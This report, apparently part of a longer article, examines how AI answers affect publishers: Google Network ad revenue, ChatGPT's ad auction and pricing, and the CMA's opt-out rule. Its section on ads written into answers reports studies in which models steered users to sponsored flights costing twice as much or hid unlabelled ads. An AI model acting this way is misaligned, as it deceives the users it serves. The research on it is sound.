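Fewer ads at a higher price usually means that ad space has become scarcer while demand has held up. If advertisers were simply leaving, the price should fall too. Data from Ozone, which sells advertising for publishers such as the Guardian and the *Wall Street Journal*, also suggest scarcity. PPC Land's *Publishers threaten to cut Google off* (2026) reports that ad requests from Ozone's publishers fell by 32% to 37% in the US and 39% to 41% in the UK in the second quarter of 2026. These figures probably exaggerate the shortage,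 because a site may send requests to several platforms for the same space. If it drops some of those platforms, requests fall without any reader seeing fewer ads.

The average price can also rise without any advertiser paying more, because AdMob grew during the quarter while AdSense shrank. Suppose Google shows 80 ads on websites at $1 each and 20 in apps at $4 each, which totals $160. A year later it shows 62 on websites and 24 in apps at the same prices, which totals $158. Impressions have fallen 14% and the average price has risen 15%, close to what Alphabet reported, but revenue from ads on websites, including newspapers' sites, has fallen 22.5%.

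A third possibility is that Google removed poor placements. On 15 June it began enforcing its ban on "back button hijacking" and dropped its own back-button ads. Impressions fell 11% over the first nine months and 14% in the third quarter, which implies a fall of roughly 9.5% in the first half of the year. The decline therefore steepened by four or five points around the time enforcement began. If the ads that disappeared were low-priced, their removal also raised the average price.

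All three explanations may be partly right. Separate figures for AdSense, AdMob and Ad Manager would show how much each explanation accounts for, but Alphabet reports only the products' combined revenue and which of them grew or shrank.

### Did the decline speed up after AI Overviews?

Network revenue was falling well before AI Overviews launched in May 2024. The table shows total revenue for the first three quarters of each year, from Alphabet's filings, to avoid comparing the busy Christmas quarter with a quiet one.

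| January to September | Google Network revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $22.4bn | |
| 2022 | $24.3bn | +8.5% |
| 2023 | $23.0bn | −5.3% |
| 2024 | $22.4bn | −2.7% |
| 2025 | $22.0bn | −2.0% |
| 2026 | $21.7bn | −1.1% |

Network revenue fell most steeply in 2023, and the decline has slowed each year since. By the second quarter of 2024, when Overviews launched, it had already fallen for eight quarters in a row, according to Peers in *Google's Shrinking Ad-Tech Business*. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose for the first time since mid-2022.

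A weaker dollar raised some of these figures by making foreign sales worth more in dollars. It added about five percentage points to Alphabet's revenue growth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the third quarter of 2025. Exchange rates don't explain the 2026 increase, because by then they were reducing Google's reported revenue.

Impressions, however, are falling faster. They dropped 5% in the first nine months of 2025 and 11% in the same months of 2026. This would be expected if AI answers were taking visits away from websites, but Overviews seem to explain only part of the fall. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that Overviews reduced search visits by about 10% over the year to early 2026. If search brings 20% to 40% of a website's visits, that would remove only 2% to 4% of its impressions. The rest of the 11% would have to come from other causes, such as AI Mode or the shift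 away from AdSense.

One quarter's revenue is weak evidence of a lasting change. In April, PPC Land attributed the 4% fall in Network revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to a structural change driven by Google's AI products. The fall then shrank to 1% in the second quarter, and revenue grew in the third, although Google had by then extended its AI answers to more searches and more countries. PPC Land's explanation is plausible, but if it is right, ad impressions should fall before revenue does, because higher prices can offset the loss of impressions.

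### Where the money went

Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, Google's quarterly advertising revenue grew by $16.2 billion, from $65.9 billion to $82 billion. Search and Google's other properties accounted for $14 billion of the increase and YouTube for $2.3 billion, while Network revenue fell by $0.1 billion. Network's share of Google's third-quarter advertising revenue fell from 15% in 2021 to 11.5% in 2024 and 9% in 2026, mostly because of growth elsewhere in the company. Cobb (2026) reported in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* that YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9% in the latest quarter.

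Network's share of the wider market has also shrunk. Its revenue of about $30 billion a year is 2.2% of the $1.34 trillion that WARC expects advertisers to spend worldwide in 2026. About 48% of Alphabet's revenue comes from the United States. If the same is true of Network, it sold about 7.5% of American internet advertising in 2022 and 5% in 2025, measured against IAB's totals. IAB has since raised its forecast for US advertising growth in 2026 to 12.3%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers*. If internet advertising grows at that rate and Network's revenue keeps falling by 1% a year, Network's share will drop to about 4.3%.

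These percentages are a rough measure of the open web's share. They overstate it because Network includes apps, and understate it because Network leaves out the ads that publishers sell directly or through other exchanges. IAB's category for display ads, 28% of US internet advertising in 2025, is a generous upper limit because it also counts banners on social networks. The open web's share of American online advertising is therefore probably well below a quarter, and it is falling because the rest of the market is growing much faster.

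### Google's own search ads

Google can answer questions on its results page without losing much advertising revenue because most searches never carried an ad. On Alphabet's April earnings call, an analyst put the historical share of searches with ads at 20%. AI Overviews appear mainly on searches for information, which send readers to publishers but rarely interest advertisers.

Overviews could be reducing sponsored clicks even though paid clicks rose 8%. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, searches with an Overview brought only about a fifth of sponsored clicks. The experiment could not rule out a 16% fall in sponsored clicks on those searches, but even that would lower the total by only about 3%, which growth in the number of searches could easily hide.

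The latest quarter's results suggest that Google may now be losing some ad clicks to AI answers too. Search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Growth in paid clicks slowed from about 12.5% in the first half of the year to 8% in the third quarter. Google says searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, though it did not publish the rate, so each search probably led to fewer paid clicks than before.

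*Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Philipp Schindler blamed the slowdown on exchange rates, cutbacks by Asian advertisers after the EU ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, and AI Mode, which carries fewer ads than an ordinary results page. The comparison with a year earlier was also harder, as Alphabet's finance chief had warned in July, because Search growth had already begun to speed up by the third quarter of 2025.

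### The antitrust case

Google's Network impressions can fall without the web carrying fewer ads, because websites may sell the same space through another company. The American antitrust case gives them a reason to switch. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over both its ad exchange and the software publishers use to manage their ads, a market in which Google had a 91% share. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €3 billion for favouring its own advertising services and ordered it to stop.

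If publishers had moved a seventh of Google's impressions to its much smaller competitors, those companies should have grown very fast. But Magnite's revenue from display ads on websites and apps rose only 5% in the third quarter. Some publishers may well have switched, but probably not enough to explain the 14% fall.

Brinkema's remedies came too late to affect the figures. *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 she refused to make Google sell its exchange or its ad software and instead ordered changes to its auction rules. The order ends "first look", which let Google's exchange bid before its rivals, and "last look", which let it see the best rival bid and beat it. It also ends the rules that stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers. Courts can begin enforcing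 changes like these within a year, so any rise in publishers' prices from stronger competition would come in 2027. Studies of AI's effect on ad prices that year will have to allow for it.

Publishers in the case argue that Google's auction rules held down their income in the years before AI. Damages claims worth $1.72 billion are going to a jury. Rijo (2026), in *Judge Castel sends Google's $1.72bn ad tech damages claims to a jury*, reports that an expert put the harm to Gannett, now USA TODAY Co., from one of these practices at $348.9 million, about three and a half times the company's current annual income from indirect advertising. A jury may reject the estimate, but if it is even roughly right, newspapers lost some of their missing revenue for reasons that predate AI Overviews.

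### Television, shops, privacy and apps

The average price of ads on Google Network rose, whereas the price of web ads should have fallen if streaming television and retail media had drawn advertisers' money away from websites. But the average could hide such a shift, because broadcasters also sell ads through Google Ad Manager. Television ads cost much more than banners, so a few more of them would raise the average even if websites were earning less per ad.

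Privacy changes also don't explain the figures well. Advertisers usually bid less when they know less about each reader, so Apple's App Tracking Transparency may help explain the decline that began in 2022, but not a rising price. Apple also blocked hundreds more data companies in iOS 27, its latest iPhone software, but that came too late in the third quarter to have had much effect.

Growth in apps is the strongest rival explanation, because it appears in Alphabet's figures. AppLovin, which sells ads inside mobile apps, increased its revenue by 68% to $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Google's AdMob is in the same business, and its growth offsets part of the decline on websites in Google's Network revenue. If AdMob made up a third of Network revenue and grew 10% in the latest quarter, the rest must have shrunk by about 3% for the total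 to grow 1.4%. If AdMob grew 20%, the rest shrank by about 8%.

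## Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Some people now ask chatbots what they used to look up on websites, and in 2026 advertisers began advertising there. On 9 February OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, started showing ads in the United States to logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, its low-cost subscription. By early December ChatGPT's ads were earning $3 billion a year at an annualized rate, about as much as the advertising companies Taboola and Teads earned together.

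### How ChatGPT picks an ad

An ad in ChatGPT is a box below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label every ad as sponsored, to keep ads from influencing answers and to keep conversations private from advertisers. It does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

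The software that chooses ads for ChatGPT runs separately from the model that writes the answers, so a fault in one doesn't hold up the other. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to find matching ads. A language model also suggests ads based on the chat. Advertisers can supply "context hints" that describe suitable conversations, but they cannot buy specific keywords as they can on Google.

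The candidates then compete in what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI does not publish the formula, but it probably multiplies each bid by the predicted click-through rate (CTR), much as Meta's auction does. If somebody asks how to learn Spanish, a language school might bid $5 a click with a predicted CTR of 0.5%, and an app might bid $3 with a predicted CTR of 1.2%. A thousand impressions are then worth $25 at the school's bid and $36 at the app's. The app wins and pays the lowest price that would have beaten the school, which is about $2.08 a click ($25 ÷ 12 expected clicks).

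### From $60 a thousand to $3 a click

At first OpenAI sold only impressions, at about $60 per thousand. That was 17 times the $3.46 per thousand that advertisers paid on the open web in the ANA study. Early campaigns had a click-through rate of 0.91%, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for search ads. At 0.91%, a thousand impressions produced about nine clicks, which cost advertisers about $6.59 each.

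In May OpenAI added cost-per-click bidding and a self-service Ads Manager (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). It now suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At a click-through rate of 0.91%, clicks priced at $3 to $5 bring OpenAI $27 to $46 per thousand impressions, well below $60. OpenAI also now earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks on, a risk that advertisers previously bore.

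The two click-through rates come from different situations. Search ads usually sit above the results, so people see them before they have found anything, while a ChatGPT ad appears below an answer that may have settled the question. Google shows ads mainly on the minority of searches where somebody may want to buy something, while ChatGPT may show an ad for a grocery delivery service to a person who wanted a recipe. Search benchmarks can also include searches for a shop by name.

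Taboola's sponsored links are a closer comparison because they also appear below content the reader came for. The matched ads on its network had click-through rates of 0.65% to 0.76%, slightly lower than ChatGPT's early rate, but ChatGPT charges far more per click.

Whether $3 a click is too much depends on what share of people who click go on to buy. If 3% do, each sale costs $100 in advertising, which could suit an insurer or a software company but not a bakery. If 10% do, each sale costs $30. Many advertisers expect ChatGPT users to be more likely to buy because these users have described what they want in detail.

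### A run rate is not a year's revenue

OpenAI's advertising business was earning at an annual rate of $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the rate had reached $1 billion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

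OpenAI aimed for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Revenue for 2026 could fall short of the first goal even with a $3 billion run rate, because a run rate scales a short period up to a full year and ChatGPT's ads earned very little for most of 2026. The table assumes steady growth between the published figures, then a $3 billion annual pace until the end of December.

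| Period in 2026 | Annualised rate | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to end of March | $0 to $0.1bn | $0.01bn |
| April to August | $0.1bn to $1bn | $0.23bn |
| September to Thanksgiving | $1bn to $2bn | $0.35bn |
| Thanksgiving to end of December | $3bn | $0.30bn |
| Total | | $0.89bn |

By this estimate, OpenAI will earn a little over a third of its target for the year. The figure in the last row is probably too high, because retailers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday.

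OpenAI's 2030 goal is harder to assess. Axios reports that the advertising group WPP Media expects generative AI ads from all companies to reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030, so OpenAI would need that entire market to meet its goal. EMARKETER forecast about $5.4 billion for ChatGPT in 2030, which looks low now that the ad business has reached more than half that annual pace in ten months.

The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Revenue grew much more slowly, from an annual rate of $1 billion to $2 billion. Average spending per advertiser therefore fell from $50,000 a year to about $20,000, so the newcomers must be spending less on average. Self-service tools bring in small firms, which fits the first prediction about generative AI, but many of these firms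 already advertise on Google or Meta. The count doesn't separate them from firms that had never advertised.

OpenAI also has more ad space than it can sell, and has signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill the rest, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Both companies also sell ad space for websites, so advertisers can now move money from news sites to ChatGPT without changing suppliers. At $3 billion of the $1.34 trillion spent on advertising worldwide, ChatGPT is still too small to have lowered websites' ad prices by much.

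### What advertisers cannot yet measure

A few days before the $1 billion announcement, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI cited an online shop whose sales from the ads over 28 days were three times what it spent on them. The shop made a profit only if its margin before advertising was above a third; at 30%, it would have got back 90 cents for every dollar spent on ads. The sales figure also includes people who would have bought anyway, and OpenAI chose the example.

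In AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, advertisers said what would persuade them to spend more. They wanted data on how competitors' ads perform, better tracking of purchases, and support for outside tools that estimate incremental sales. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without the ad. The tools usually estimate them by comparing people who could see an ad with similar people who could not.

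The delay between seeing an ad and buying is one reason the ads' effect is hard to measure. Somebody who asks for help with a résumé may see an ad for the design software Canva, ignore it and subscribe two months later. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a measurement company that also advertises on ChatGPT, said his firm needs about six months of data to model such effects. Until then, he said, the money "will remain in 'test' budgets". Many advertisers also received free credits from OpenAI. The company excludes these from its $1 billion figure, but they make it harder to know how many advertisers would stay at full price.

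OpenAI has since added tools, including partnerships with attribution firms, which estimate which ad led to a sale (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). ChatGPT's ad system writes its own queries from each conversation and matches ads to them. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers still cannot see these queries and that OpenAI has no plans to show them. Hiding the queries protects users' privacy, but a shop that pays $4 a click cannot find out which questions brought in buyers.

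### Google and the other assistants

Google began showing ads in AI Overviews on phones in the United States in October 2024 and started testing them in AI Mode in May 2025. It takes the ads from advertisers' ordinary search and shopping campaigns, so it did not have to recruit advertisers for its AI answers. The ads are labelled and can appear above, below or inside an Overview. At launch, advertisers could not buy these places separately or see separate results for them.

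Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, told investors in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as other searches. That fits Agarwal and Sen's finding that hiding Overviews made no clear difference to sponsored clicks. AI Mode, however, carries fewer ads, so Google has less to gain than OpenAI from moving people to a chatbot. An ad below a chatbot conversation is new income for OpenAI, but at Google that conversation may replace a results page with four ads.

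Microsoft has shown ads in its Copilot chatbot since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. In January 2026 it introduced Copilot Checkout, which lets people buy things inside the conversation. Meta can earn money from chats without showing ads in them, because it uses what people tell its assistant to choose their ads on Facebook and Instagram.

Other companies have decided against ads. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. It sells mostly to businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less revenue than a company with a billion free users would. The search assistant Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, but by February 2026 it was phasing ads out because its executives thought ads would make people doubt its answers.

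### Advertising written into the answer

All of these companies could go further and let advertisers pay for a place in the text of the answer. A reader can ignore an ad in a labelled box and still use the answer. If the model recommends a hotel because the hotel paid, the reader cannot tell which sentence is advertising or which cheaper hotel the answer left out. A "Sponsored" label on the sentence would identify the advertising but not the cheaper hotel.

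Other forms fall between these two. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose a book without knowing that the researchers had designated a fifth of the products as sponsored. One chatbot put the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, while another argued for them.

Current methods of judging such ads can reward them for being hard to notice. *NaiAD* (2026) proposes a five-point scale for ads in generated answers. An ad gets full marks for effectiveness if it is "seamlessly integrated" into the text and describes how the product would be used. But an ad that blends in too well for readers to notice could count as deceptive under the FTC's rules. *LLMAdBench* (2026) instead has people compare two versions of the same answer and asks separately which flows better, which ad is easier to notice, which they would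 click on and which feels less manipulative. A company that trained its model only on the answers about clicks could end up with ads that feel more manipulative.

Models are easy to steer towards sponsored products. In an earlier study, researchers gently instructed 23 leading models to favour sponsored flights, and most recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment, and got nearly the same result. It then tested four prompts that a user could type to avoid the promotion. The one that worked was about thirty tokens long and asked for a table. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side, which makes it harder for the model to leave out an unfavourable one. This defence helps only people who suspect the model is promoting something, and a company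 could train its model to resist it.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on whether people notice ads in chatbot answers. It gave 179 participants a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled personalised ads in its answers, or one with labelled ads. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive. The higher rating may have little to do with advertising, since an answer that names a specific product can feel more helpful than a general one.

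When asked in advance, people dislike the idea of ads in chatbot answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 31 called such ads unacceptable and two called them acceptable. Many worried about hidden advertising. OpenAI says its labelled ad boxes have had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Both results can be true, because people complain about ads on other services too and keep using them. But OpenAI has not published those measures, and trust in labelled boxes is weak evidence that people would trust paid sentences within an answer.

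### Detecting paid sentences

Software might detect ads that people miss. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) had language models insert ads into answers and then trained small text classifiers to find them. The classifiers scored above 0.9 on both precision, the share of flagged texts that contained ads, and recall, the share of ads they caught. General-purpose language models did worse when simply asked to find the ads.

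An ad blocker built this way would work less well in daily use, where most answers contain no ad. Suppose it catches 90% of ads and wrongly flags 5% of clean answers, and one answer in a hundred contains an ad. It would flag about six answers in a hundred, and only about 15% of those would contain an ad. It would also have learned how particular models wrote ads in 2024, and newer models write them more subtly.

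A classifier cannot tell from a single answer whether a chatbot is hiding a sponsor's rivals. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same question many times, ideally before and after the sponsor starts paying, and count how often each brand appears. Regulators could do this without access to the model, although personalised answers would make it expensive.

### An auction for a paragraph

Selling a place in the text requires an auction that runs while the model is writing. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It sells the answer in segments, such as paragraphs, and works like this for each one:

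1. Each advertiser submits a bid, the most it will pay for a click.
2. The system scores how relevant each ad is to the question and the text so far.
3. It multiplies bid by relevance, and then by a random number drawn separately for each ad.
4. The ad with the highest result wins, and the model writes the paragraph with that ad in it.
5. If the user clicks, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers.

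The random numbers come from a distribution that gives each ad a chance of winning equal to its share of the total of bid × relevance. Here are three invented advertisers competing for a paragraph about what to pack for a hike:

| | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot maker | $2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 40% | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| Travel insurer | $10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 33% | 0.8 | 0.80 |
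| Tent shop | $4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The boot maker wins this draw and pays 89 cents a click, the lowest bid that would still have beaten the insurer: 0.80 ÷ (0.6 × 1.5) = $0.89. Bidding more than $2 would leave this price unchanged and only add wins at prices above $2, which is more than a click is worth to the boot maker. Advertisers therefore do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. The randomness spreads the paragraphs among advertisers, so the largest bidder doesn't appear in every one.

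In the insurer's case, revenue conflicts with quality. The insurer has little to do with packing, yet its $10 bid wins it a third of the paragraphs. The platform could refuse ads below a minimum relevance, but it would give up the highest bid in the auction. The researchers also found trade-offs among the measures they tracked, including revenue and text quality, when they gave the model more freedom over where to place the ads.

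ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so ad revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion is $2.50 per user. If 0.5% of readers click an irrelevant sponsored paragraph and each click earns $5, the paragraph brings in 2.5 cents per reader. By this rough calculation, the platform loses money if the paragraph drives away more than one reader in a hundred for a year. That is a high threshold for a single ad, but the platform records the 2.5 cents the same day and has no record of why a user left months later. The risk of these unrecorded losses may be a better argument for keeping ads in a separate box than any promise about principles.

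### Whether websites get a share

When a chatbot uses a website's article in an answer, the chatbot company, rather than the website, sells any ad shown with the answer. OpenAI says its advertising supports free access to ChatGPT and the infrastructure behind it, and it does not mention a share for publishers in its announcements about ads. It pays some publishers for licences, but those payments are separate from its ad sales. Google has never shared revenue from ads on its own results pages with the sites it lists there.

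In July 2024 Perplexity began offering partner publishers a percentage of the revenue from ads shown with answers that cited their pages, but the program lost its main source of money when the company turned away from ads. In 2025 it started Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. ProRata, a smaller company that runs the answer engine Gist, offers publishers half of its revenue, divided according to how much each source contributed to an answer.

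Such a share would be small for each site. At $27 per thousand impressions, one ad earns the chatbot company 2.7 cents. If five cited sites split a quarter of that equally, each would get about 0.14 cents. The example website earns 1.5 cents from a visit, so it would need about 11 citations in answers with ads to make up for one lost visit. Many answers carry no ad, and OpenAI does not sell ads in answers about health or politics, so a health site could be cited in thousands of answers and earn nothing from them.

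If ChatGPT shared a quarter of its $3 billion in ad revenue with websites, all the sites in the world would split $750 million a year. Google Network takes in about $30 billion a year and passes most of it on to publishers.

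## Opt-outs, lawsuits and licence payments for publishers

A share of chatbot advertising would replace little of what websites have lost, so publishers have tried other ways to get back readers or money. They can withhold their articles from AI systems, sue companies that use the articles, or sell licences. Britain has gone furthest in helping publishers withhold their content. Since 3 December 2026, its competition regulator, the CMA, has required Google to let websites keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving ordinary search results.

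### What the UK rule requires

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google's search business as having "strategic market status", which allows the regulator to impose rules on it. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) summarises the first such rule, under which Google must let publishers withhold their content from training its AI models and from "grounding", in which the software looks up pages and bases its answer on them. Google may not punish a site for refusing, for example by ranking it lower. It must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI answers and how many clicks they get, and must credit its sources clearly.

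The rule covers publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers shown to people in the UK. Google has until 3 March 2027 to add a control for individual pages. It had argued that such a control would require it to re-crawl websites constantly, but the CMA saw no evidence of this.

The CMA turned down several other requests from publishers. They wanted separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and many wanted Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. They also objected that Google may still collect withheld articles from open-source datasets, but the CMA allowed this because anyone can use those datasets.

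### The switch Google built

Website owners can opt out of Google's generative AI search features through Search Console, its free service for them. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, an owner can exclude a whole site or one section of it, and the change usually takes effect within a couple of days. Sites are included by default. Opting out doesn't stop Google from training its models on the site; blocking that requires an older setting called Google-Extended.

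Google began testing the switch in the UK in June and offered it to all websites worldwide on 31 August (Search Engine Roundtable, *Global*, 2026). It made click counts available worldwide on 1 December (Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026). The UK rule does not require Google to offer either one outside the UK, so Google could withdraw them elsewhere.

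Accounts differ on how many publishers have used the switch. MediaCat's *Study* says many UK publishers have blocked Google's AI features. But Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until the click data arrives (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google's compliance reports to the CMA must include data on how publishers use the controls.

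### One site's choice

The example site with a million visits a month gets 400,000 of them from search, each worth 1.5 cents in advertising. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews brought about 8% of all clicks. If they bring the same share of this site's search visits, opting out puts 32,000 visits and $480 a month at risk. If the share is 21%, as one site that opted out estimated, it puts 84,000 visits and $1,260 a month at risk.

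The site might not lose all of that, because some readers would use its ordinary listing instead (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*). To break even at 8%, it would need about 9% more clicks on its ordinary listings. It is unlikely to get them, because the Overview would stay at the top of the page and draw on another site's article. Shepard (2026) excluded a site and concluded in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that doing so would probably reduce traffic.

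A site would gain much more from opting out if its rivals did too. Suppose five sites share the clicks from 100,000 searches a month that trigger an Overview. The table uses the experiment's averages of 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.61 without one, and assumes that 8% of the clicks come through the Overview's links.

| Sites that leave | Clicks for each site that left | Clicks for each site that stayed |
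|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,600 |
| One | 6,992 | 7,752 |
| Four | 6,992 | 10,032 |
| All five | 12,200 | – |

If all five sites leave and Google has nothing to build an Overview from, each gets 61% more clicks. None would then gain by returning, because that would bring back the Overview and cut the returning site's clicks to 10,032. A boycott could therefore hold among sites that already rank well.

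A joint opt-out by the five sites would fail as soon as a sixth site offered Google a usable article. A site with no ordinary clicks to lose could gain 3,040 clicks by supplying the Overview, while the five that left would remain at 6,992. An AI-written article costs about 10 cents, so some site would surely supply one. Google's models can also answer many simple questions from what they learned in training.

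The German publisher Axel Springer tried something similar in 2014, when it stopped Google from showing excerpts of its articles. It reversed the decision after two weeks, reporting that visits from search had fallen by about 40%. Publishers that use the new switch face less risk, because it leaves their ordinary listings unchanged.

Withholding works better for articles that have no substitute on other sites. Thousands of pages explain how to remove wine stains, but a newspaper's investigation or a laboratory test of 40 mattresses may have no substitute until other sites rewrite it. The control for individual pages should help, since a publisher could withhold its original work and leave the rest in.

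### What the new click data can settle

When Google released the click counts, it announced that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported that across ten sites, the combined rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search. Both can be correct because Google counts every site equally, while a combined rate gives the most weight to sites with the most impressions.

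Neither figure is enough to decide whether a publisher should leave. Even with a low click-through rate, AI features add clicks if the ordinary listing would not have got them. Wilson-Beales also warns that the AI figures may include clicks on Top Stories, a box of news headlines that sometimes appears inside an Overview. A news site that leaves could lose its place there, although Google has not confirmed this.

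A site can get better evidence by excluding some sections and comparing them with similar sections it leaves in. Dicker's point about timing matters for such a test. The click data arrived four days after Black Friday, and a site that earns commission on Christmas shopping has good reason to wait until January to run the test.

### The regulator's case and the economists' reply

The CMA's main argument is that the right to opt out gives publishers bargaining power and gives Google more reason to pay them or send them readers. The regulator extended the right to foreign publishers partly so that British sites would not lose readers to foreign rivals that couldn't opt out. It also expects consumers to benefit from clearer sources and better-funded websites.

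Some respondents to the CMA's consultation doubted that publishers could afford to use the right, and wanted the CMA to move faster on payment terms. The CMA replied that it would watch what publishers receive and bring forward further measures if needed. The 2024 act that created these powers lets the CMA fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a rule, but this one sets no price for content.

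Agarwal and Sen made a more basic objection to opt-outs on ProMarket, a University of Chicago site about competition policy. They found that Overviews reduce clicks by being on the page, so letting one publisher opt out does not remove the cause. They suggest more prominent links and page designs that make the original articles easy to reach. Regulators could also limit how high an Overview appears, since only those at the very top reduced clicks in the experiment, though moving them might not restore every click.

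They also worry that appearing in Overviews and ranking well may reinforce each other over time. Google promises not to use the switch as a ranking signal, but that promise would not cover indirect effects, such as a site becoming less well known because fewer people see its name.

The CMA's argument is strongest for publishers with distinctive work, while the economists' argument is strongest for other publishers. David Buttle, who founded the publishers' coalition SPUR, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors to keep them in voluntarily without paying them. If he is right, the rule could benefit even publishers that never use it.

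### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

Many publishers have blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for chatbots. They do this by naming the crawler in robots.txt, a public file used to ask automated visitors to stay away. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare traffic at publishers that blocked AI crawlers with traffic at those that did not. After large publishers blocked the crawlers, their total traffic fell by 23% and visits by real people fell by 14%, relative to publishers that did not block them.

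The gap between these figures may come from the crawlers' own visits. If blocking removed all of them, crawlers must have made up about a tenth of measured traffic, since 0.77 ÷ 0.86 is about 0.90. The 14% fall is harder to explain. Chatbots account for less than 1% of news sites' pageviews, so losing every link from a chatbot would explain only a small part of it. The rest would have to come from losing readers who saw a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer and later visited its site some other way.

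The loss of readers may instead have come from another change made around the same time as blocking. Publishers chose whether and when to block, and those that did may have been protecting a subscription business. If they also tightened their paywalls, casual readers would have left even without the blocking. A publisher that already expected to lose readers to AI might also have blocked sooner. The method cannot separate the effect of blocking from that of a new policy adopted in the same months.

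The study is therefore good evidence that blocking did not bring readers back, but weaker evidence that it drove them away. It also provides little evidence about Google's switch, because Google writes Overviews from pages that its ordinary search crawler collects, so newspapers that blocked ChatGPT's crawler could still appear in them.

### In Brussels and the American courts

In mid-2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that Overviews had reduced publishers' traffic, readership and revenue, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Commission opened a formal investigation that December into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI answers without paying fairly or giving them a real way to refuse. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. The investigation was still open when the CMA announced its rule in June 2026,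 and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it. Google's worldwide switch partly addresses the concern about refusal but not the one about payment.

American courts have so far been less receptive. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims against Google by the homework-help company Chegg and by Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A judge who dismisses a complaint normally assumes that the facts in it are true and asks whether they would break the law, so these rulings do not show that Overviews had no effect on traffic.

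The New York Times and Ziff Davis have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers need to show that copying their articles was unlawful, and one factor a court weighs is harm to the market for those articles. Agarwal and Sen think their results could be a starting point for assessing that harm, although their experiment tested Google's summaries rather than ChatGPT.

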